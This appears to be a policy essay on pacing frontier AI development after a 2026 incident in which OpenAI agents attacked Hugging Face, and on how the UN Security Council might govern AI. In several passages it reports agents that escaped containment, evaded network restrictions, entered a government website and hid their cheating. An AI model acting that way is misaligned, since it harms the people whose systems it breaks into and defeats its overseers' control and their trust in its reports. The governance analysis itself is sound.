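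Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had failed to act on several early signs. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed everything. Outsiders were able to study the agents' behaviour, but only after the breach.

### Pauses that each company chose alone

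Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table lists what each company stopped.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From late July; restored case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
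| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pauses to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company used the time to isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House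 it would delay the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Anthropic's pause followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had left a test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in another test. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models", but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped only the riskier training tasks and had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August. In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic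 had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

OpenAI's late-September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in training had evaded network restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company then shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

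All of these pauses were unilateral, because neither company made its own restraint conditional on the other's. Still, events resembled the early steps of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. OpenAI disclosed a failure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found its incidents and stopped some work. But the companies had no common test and no common standard for resuming, and Google, Meta and xAI could carry on as before.

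The pauses are also weak evidence against Anthropic's argument that a careful company would lose too much by stopping alone. OpenAI said they caused significant cost and delay, but a company may be able to withstand a pause of a few weeks and not a longer one. Both companies were also fixing faults that threatened their own business. A company that paused only because of a danger to the public would have less to gain.

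According to Fortune (2026), in the first half of the summer export controls had already taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A state can therefore block a release, but stopping training would require it to know more about what happens inside the company.

### The letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical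 and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They argued that no single company or country could do it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorsed the request and stressed that it concerned preparation for later coordination. The letter bound nobody, including the companies whose executives signed it, but it showed that many employees with inside knowledge of the research wanted a means of slowing it. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

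In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within a company, which puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing across the field as soon as possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety could keep up. He did not propose a moratorium, and expected progress still to seem fast. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the measures he proposed:

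1. Developers give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
3. Democratic and authoritarian countries coordinate with one another, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

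Anthropic committed to independent evaluators even if no other company did. Altman then said OpenAI would adopt them too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding capabilities would do little about agents that cause harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

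Embedded evaluators could provide some of the early warning that pacing needs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator at OpenAI could see a secret training run before the model reached the market. But this would reassure Anthropic only if the evaluator could report the run to Anthropic or to a regulator it trusted. Much therefore depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators and what they may publish. Anthropic's scaling policy lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. A similar rule could apply to evaluators who work inside companies.

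### Who could check, and what a breach would cost

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. More of the leading American companies back the accord than back Amodei's plan, but these provisions concern oversight, not speed. The accord is also voluntary. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court would enforce it.

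The main commitments compare as follows:

| Commitment | Who was bound | Who could check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at signing | Anyone who reads the companies' own publications | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, April 2026 | Anthropic | Its staff and board, and an outside reviewer of procedures about once a year | Bad publicity |
| Pauses of July to September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, each by its own decision | Mainly the company itself | No set penalty |
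| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, each by its own pledge | The evaluators | Exposure, if they can publish |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | An external auditor | No legal penalty |

Bad publicity can matter to companies that need to recruit researchers and reassure customers, but it may not outweigh the value of winning a race. California's SB 53 adds a legal penalty by letting the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. But Anthropic meets that requirement with a document separate from its scaling policy, so breaking the scaling policy alone may not lead to a fine. The maximum fine is also very small for a company with billions in revenue.

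The companies carried out some of what they announced. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards before it restarted the large run, and let outside researchers examine the attack. Anthropic later published an assessment of its own incidents, admitting that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour. These repairs were made within each company, but the limits on progress in Amodei's second step would need an agreement between companies.

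By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law and described Anthropic's voluntary actions. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei named five elements that a law should include at a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of other laws. A law could bind companies that had made no pledge and penalize violations.

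### The danger of a cartel

Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law even if their motive is safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits.

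Competition authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic postponed their next models together, each could keep charging for its current models without fear that the other would release a better one. Competitors have also used joint technical standards to avoid making improvements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

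A safety motive is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that it could forbid competitive bidding because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety, and left that decision to Congress.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing only what safety requires, such as reports of a security flaw, and letting each firm decide its own response. The events of July and August fit this pattern. But this approach rules out a mutual promise to slow down, which is what makes coordination valuable. Companies would have stronger protection if government ordered the slowdown or approved the agreement. The US Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out certain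 voluntary agreements under government supervision, and officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a pause in AI training. Anthropic's demand for a "lawful" mechanism and Amodei's provision for government involvement both fit this second approach. It also gives someone outside the industry the power to end the pause.

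### Leaders asking everyone to slow down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown then might preserve its lead. Strict safety standards could also cost small companies more, relative to their income, than large ones.

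Even a company with selfish motives may propose a good rule. Embedded evaluators burden Anthropic and could expose its failures to investors, so that part of the plan is hard to explain as merely an attempt to block competitors. The limits on progress are more suspect, because a company that helps write them can do so in its own favour. Having legislators and independent experts set the limits would remedy this.

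People who want more caution make a different criticism. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its example prompts rivals to adopt better practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. Thezvi accepts that this can happen but thinks even Anthropic's standards are inadequate. Anthropic can't set an example at the frontier without helping to advance it, which encourages others to race. The history of its scaling policy supports both views. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and they may now follow it in dropping promises to pause.

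### Companies and countries outside

Meta has shown little interest in a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied the industry did not need one. He cited Meta's decision to delay a model as evidence that companies could rely on their own judgement. OpenAI relied on its own judgement in June and missed the warning signs, which is a reason to doubt his argument. Nvidia sells the processors on which most developers train their models. A slower race would probably reduce its orders, so it has reason to oppose limits on training even though it would not have to pause a leading model itself.

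As the race model implies, a refusal matters less if the company is far behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto says he believes that OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level with each other and well ahead of everyone else. If he is right, neither could slow down much alone, but together they could give up part of their shared lead. The time available would depend on how quickly others catch up. OpenAI warned in August that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown.

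Some of those other developers are in China, and none signed the White House Accord. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* described the call for pacing as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei's plan lends this charge some support, since companies in democratic countries would agree on limits before anyone brought China in. Starting with the democracies is easier, and a working system of evaluators would give later negotiators something to copy. But a Chinese developer that had no part in writing the rules would have little reason to accept them, and if it refused, American companies would find it harder to justify slowing down.

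The US government was not ready to lead either. Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The governments whose agreement they needed already had seats there.

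## The UN Security Council and its meetings on AI

The UN Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, elects ten others for two-year terms. The Council can impose duties on every state, including states that had no vote on those duties. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, but none led to a binding decision.

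### Votes and powers

Under Article 27 of the Charter, nine votes are enough to settle a procedural question, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, even though the article refers to the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. The Council settled on this reading in its early years, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in 1971.

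| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 permanent member | 0 | Fails |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes |
| 9 | 6 elected members | 0 | Passes |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails |

In April 2024, 13 Council members supported a draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. A permanent member can also abstain to let a measure pass without endorsing it, as China and Russia did in March 2011, when the Council authorised force in Libya with ten votes in favour and five abstentions.

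Holding a meeting is a procedural matter, so no single country can keep AI off the agenda. The United States could not have vetoed the meeting that France called in September 2026, but it could have vetoed any resulting resolution.

Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its strongest powers, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or communications with a country. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can use force under Article 42. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever signed the necessary agreement, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead.

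Suppose a country lets a company keep training a model whose agents have shut down hospitals abroad. The Council could find that this threatens the peace and order every state to stop selling AI chips to that country. It could also order states to cut the country's network connections and, in an extreme case, authorise an attack on the data centre. A permanent member could veto any of these decisions.

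Much of what the Council produces is weaker. It can make recommendations or issue a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all 15 members and normally creates no new legal duty.

### A duty that no state could decline

Most decisions under these articles concern one country or conflict. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is an exception that matters for AI because it sets general rules. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what governments did and bound only the states that had joined them.

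The resolution bars states from supporting non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to do so, and they must control the relevant materials, including by accounting for them, guarding them and checking exports. These duties also apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which have not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

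A committee of the Council's members collects national reports and matches states that need help with those that can provide it. The resolution sets no penalty for a state that fails to act, and many states have been slow to pass the laws.

A similar resolution on AI could require each state to make its developers test whether their models can help with weapons, guard the models against theft and report AI agents that escape from a test. It would apply to countries that refuse to sign a treaty, and it could take months to negotiate, while a treaty might take years. The problem is similar in one important respect, which is that a private group can cause harm across borders and a single country with lax laws can give it a base.

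Resolution 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' arsenals, which made it easy for them to support. A comparable rule on frontier AI, by contrast, would apply to some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China. The resolution's 2004 definition of a non-state actor covers people and entities acting without a state's lawful authority, so it could exclude a company that trains a dangerous model with its government's permission.

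Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that 15 countries should not make laws for the rest of the world, but it eventually voted for the resolution. Supporters replied that the gap was too urgent to wait for a treaty. Countries would probably have the same argument over any attempt to regulate AI this way.

### Three meetings from 2023 to 2025

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Members also discussed AI at informal sessions called Arria-formula meetings, including one on AI's effect on hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

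James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the council's first meeting on AI. China's representative said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American representative warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint reported in *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's representative doubted that anyone knew enough about the risks to treat AI as a threat to global stability.

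Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Council members they could not rely on the few leading companies to guarantee the safety of their systems. He wanted governments to work first on ways to test for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the agencies for nuclear energy, civil aviation and climate science as possible models.

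Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting on 19 December 2024. Guterres said that AI was developing faster than governments could regulate it. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), members described benefits such as preventing conflicts and supporting peacekeepers, and dangers including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and greater inequality. Most of these dangers depend on what people choose to do with AI. Members discussed loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of everyone involved, less.

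South Korea held an open debate on AI as the main event of its presidency in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, as the expected speakers from outside the Council. According to the United Nations' official summary, *10005th Meeting (PM)*, France's delegate spoke of using AI for the common good, while David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, saw resilience as the only way forward.

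By then the United States, which had convened the previous meeting, had come to oppose the kind of rules that other members wanted to discuss. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the meeting that he wanted American AI to become the global standard. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS.

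None of the three meetings ended with a resolution on AI. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center discusses in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The four members could issue a statement on their own, but a Council decision needs at least nine votes.

### The case put to the Council in September 2026

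France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting for 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the first the Council had devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Governments were also raising AI far more often, mentioning it in 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

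OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had taken place in July, and another incident was reported on the day of the meeting. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and accessed non-public files. *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a report by the Polish radio broadcaster RMF24, identifies the site as a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

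The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, named four outside speakers: Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Global Times had reported beforehand, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, that two Chinese developers would also speak, but Stanciuc lists neither.

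Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. He told members that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to promote their products, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. That claim is well supported, because METR and Redwood Research had examined the Hugging Face attack separately from OpenAI.

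Amodei spoke third, by video. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue in global security, too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries. The two main risks he identified were that terrorists might use AI to build biological weapons and that models might advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thought AI could resemble a country of geniuses in a data centre within one or two years.

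Sam Altman was more concerned with who should make the most important decisions. He said laboratories in San Francisco should not make them alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* also quotes him as saying that rival countries have worked together before when a powerful new technology appeared.

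### What the speakers wanted governments to do

Amodei asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make such weapons and Resolution 1540 requires them to stop non-state actors from doing so. For the same reason, it would add little unless it also set requirements for developers, such as testing whether a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The ban could build on some American support, since Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would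 lead an effort to enforce the convention and would use AI to help verify compliance.

International reporting could bring a more immediate benefit. The Australian public learned of the June intrusion three months later. An early warning might have led other companies to check their own test systems before July, if OpenAI had recognised the importance of what its staff saw in May.

Amodei's request for common testing standards is close to what Clark asked for in 2023. Since then, developers have learned a great deal about testing and governments have set up institutes to do it, but the standards still do not exist internationally.

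Bengio's proposals were more demanding. He argued that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and later that it was safe to deploy. He also proposed compulsory liability insurance, a shared definition of an AI incident so that countries could compare reports, and licences like those governments require for medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. The published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, ends its list of remedies with international agreements to guarantee that systems are safe by design.

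A licence to train addresses the events of July better than a licence to sell, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. It also requires proof that may not exist yet. Nobody can test a model before training it, so the experts would have to judge the developer's methods, its containment and the results from smaller models.

He rejected the claim that companies are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, though he added that nobody should count on it. The pauses of that summer were too short to show whether he was right. People's choices produced the race, but the race model implies that one company cannot undo them alone. This supports binding rules more than it supports relying on companies to slow down voluntarily.

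Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure that each AI technology it releases is safe. His statement sounds firmer than the company's written policy, in which promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. It also refers only to releases, whereas all the incidents Anthropic reported over the summer occurred during tests.

According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models placed more limits on what users could do. His example complicates the case for restrictions, because a rule that made every model refuse to analyse an attack would leave victims weaker, while attackers might use systems that don't follow it. Agreed limits on hacking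 ability would therefore need exceptions for defenders, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. At present the companies decide, including for customers in countries that have no influence over them.

### The American and Chinese answers

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause AI development or create new global structures. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports his recommendation that each country regulate AI for its own people, as the American people's representatives would for theirs. He called the technology "superintelligence", a word Trump had chosen the day before for all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability.

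MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed steps the government had taken to oversee the technology: it had worked with leading developers on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He also argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so the Council should concentrate on sharing good practice.

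Many governments have very little of the expertise they need, but even a country with excellent regulators can be unable to protect itself from a model trained elsewhere. Australia could not inspect OpenAI's training runs in June. It could prosecute the company or restrict its sales afterwards, or ask Washington to act. Under the arrangement Kratsios prefers, Australia's safety would depend largely on American law.

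China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He spent much of his speech attacking unnamed powers that he said want a monopoly of technology and "digital hegemony". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* takes this as a reference to the United States. Fu objected to exclusive groups of countries that force others to choose a side and warned that separate technical standards would endanger security. He supported open-source development and wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

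The Hong Kong outlet etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) also reports remarks on military AI by Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN. He urged states to avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans. States can accept such a principle more easily than an inspection, and he did not explain in his speech how one country would confirm that another follows it.

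His complaint about exclusive groups also applies to Amodei's plan to start with the democracies. The United States would object to a global body even if China joined it. The two countries were therefore rejecting different things, and a compromise on membership alone would not satisfy both.

Britain and France took positions closer to those of the companies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology firms, and promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. France's Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate AI.

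RMF24 reported that the meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. The United States could have vetoed a resolution on Amodei's testing standards even if the other 14 members had favoured it. The speeches still have some use, because employees of the companies, legislators and smaller states can now cite what the chief executives said in public about the danger. The two leading powers also stated their objections precisely enough for others to look for a narrower proposal.

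### What a council for AI would copy

A future agreement could work through the Council or copy parts of its design. Council members could use their existing powers to pass a resolution like 1540 or issue an order against a particular country. They could also create a subsidiary committee under Article 29. Alternatively, states could write a new treaty that sets up a separate body on the same pattern, with its own members and votes. Only a separate body would let them choose which features of the Council to keep.

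The Council's small membership is the most obvious feature to copy, because 15 governments can negotiate a text more quickly than 193, but choosing the members would be difficult. The United States and China would have to be included, since most frontier developers are based there. Britain and France have significant AI research, but Russia has no comparable role in frontier AI. The Netherlands would have a stronger claim to a seat than several permanent members, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, has no seat at the UN.

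The Charter also requires each member to have a representative at UN headquarters at all times (Article 28), so that the Council can meet at any hour. An AI council would need the same readiness. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about three days, and a body that met twice a year would have learned of the attack long after it ended. But readiness only helps if someone raises an alarm, and OpenAI's own monitoring did so only after the attack. The council would therefore need to receive incident reports directly from companies.

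The Security Council's power to make binding decisions would be harder to reproduce in a new council for AI. Security Council decisions bind all UN members because each accepted the Charter, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations override their obligations under other treaties. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and most treaties allow a party to leave. The new council's decisions would also reach companies indirectly, through national law. If it ordered a pause in training above a certain amount of compute, the US government would still need a law or regulation obliging OpenAI and Anthropic to comply. States could pass such laws when they join, so that the council's decisions take effect at once.

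The last feature is the veto, and each extra state that holds it can only lower the share of proposals that pass. Suppose each holder would block one proposal in ten, independently of the others. Of the proposals that have enough votes, 81 per cent would pass with two holders, 59 per cent with five, and 35 per cent with ten. Real governments do not vote independently. Allies tend to agree, so five holders in two blocs might block little more than two holders would.

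### Keeping the powers in

One argument for a veto is that a powerful state may leave an organization when others outvote it. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute. The next month, Japan announced that it would withdraw from the League. No permanent member of the Security Council, all of which have a veto, has left the UN.

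Simple arithmetic shows why a state might insist on a veto before it joins. Suppose a state would gain 3 from the restraint of others, but sees a one in five chance that a majority will impose a decision that makes it lose 20. Its expected loss of 4 is greater than the gain, so it stays out. With a veto, it can block that decision. Other members will also block some measures it wants, but if it loses 1 from this, joining still brings a net gain of 2.

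The veto also prevents the Council from committing its members to a war with a nuclear-armed power. Without it, a majority could order sanctions or force against the United States, China or Russia. An AI council without a veto might order something that no sensible government would carry out.

These arguments explain why states would join better than why they would comply. Membership has value only if it changes what members do, and a veto holder can block any finding against itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. A council for AI with the same veto rule could not act against the United States or China, the two states where a breach would matter most. They could also protect their allies, as permanent members have often done.

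The remaining targets would be weaker states, small companies and criminal groups. Action against them might be worthwhile, especially as capable models become available for anyone to download. But it would also create the inequality that makes other countries distrust non-proliferation, because states with a veto would develop frontier AI and punish others for trying to do the same. In the example above, if a rival's veto makes its restraint worthless, the gain of 3 disappears, and both powers remain in an agreement that neither has to keep.

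States could soften the veto without abolishing it. The Council did so in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-compliance, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although China and Russia disputed their validity.

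An AI agreement could work in the same way. If inspectors found that a country had exceeded a limit on training, its access to foreign chips would end after 30 days unless the council voted to continue it. The accused country could not use its veto to prevent this. However, the permanent members accepted this rule for Iran, not for themselves. The United States and China would have to agree in advance to a penalty they could not later block, which is nearly the same as giving up the veto. They might accept this for modest penalties, such as publishing the inspectors' findings or releasing other members from their own limits.

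Since April 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto, which exposes that state to public objections. This will not stop a government that considers the matter vital, but it may discourage vetoes cast for convenience.

A veto seems worth accepting in an early body that collects reports, sets common tests and calls emergency meetings, since none of that works without the two leading powers. But the veto would make the body a poor basis for an agreement that depends on punishing those powers. To enforce such an agreement, each would have to rely mainly on its own ability to respond if the other cheated.

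### Who has asked for one

Few people have proposed an exact copy of the Security Council for AI. Most proposals borrow only some of its features, and some would create much weaker bodies. At the 2023 meeting, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, where experts might agree more easily than diplomats. Such a group could advise members but not make binding decisions. Guterres's three models in 2023 were all specialised agencies or scientific bodies, and none has a veto or can order sanctions.

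The speakers in September 2026 mainly described rules. In his text, Bengio calls for licences, incident reporting and "real global dialogue", but doesn't specify which institution should run them. Barrot's "international framework" could mean a treaty, an agency or a set of standards. The choice matters because an agency that sets standards needs technical authority, while a body that orders penalties needs political power.

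Others have made proposals closer to the Council. Finland and Norway made one of several calls in 2026 about a UN institution for frontier AI. MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty that includes an Executive Council with a veto.

### Objections to the mandate

Some governments doubt that AI belongs before the Council. Russia objected in 2023 that too little was known about the danger. That position is harder to maintain after AI agents have broken into a company and a government website, but a broader objection remains. Most uses of AI concern health, work, education or trade, and a body that deals with war might treat them all as security problems. *الصين*, in the Egyptian outlet El Balad, reports Fu's warning to another Council debate against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up barriers to technology. He also supports the UN as the main channel for governing technology.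 China can therefore favour UN rules on AI and still oppose the Council using its coercive powers to enforce them.

The UN Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and the Council has included non-military threats. In September 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. It urged countries to send help and lift travel restrictions, but imposed no penalties. Any permanent member can veto a resolution that would widen the Council's remit. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft on climate change and security that had won 12 votes, partly because it considered the subject better suited to other UN bodies.

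The better reply to the objection is to limit what comes before the Council. Its purpose covers attacks across borders, help with biological weapons and systems that escape control, but not copyright, employment or the quality of AI in schools. The General Assembly, which created the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs, can deal with these wider subjects without the threat of sanctions, and its resolutions on them do not bind states.

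### Objections to who sits there

The Council's membership is a more serious weakness. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, and neither does India. The last enlargement, in 1965, raised the elected members from six to ten and left the permanent members as they were in 1945. Two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify any further change to the Charter, so each of the five can protect its own position.

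Fu told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Bengio similarly said that everyone should share in decisions that affect everyone. Altman's standard of governments accountable to their people raises a different problem, because several Council members, including permanent ones, do not hold competitive elections.

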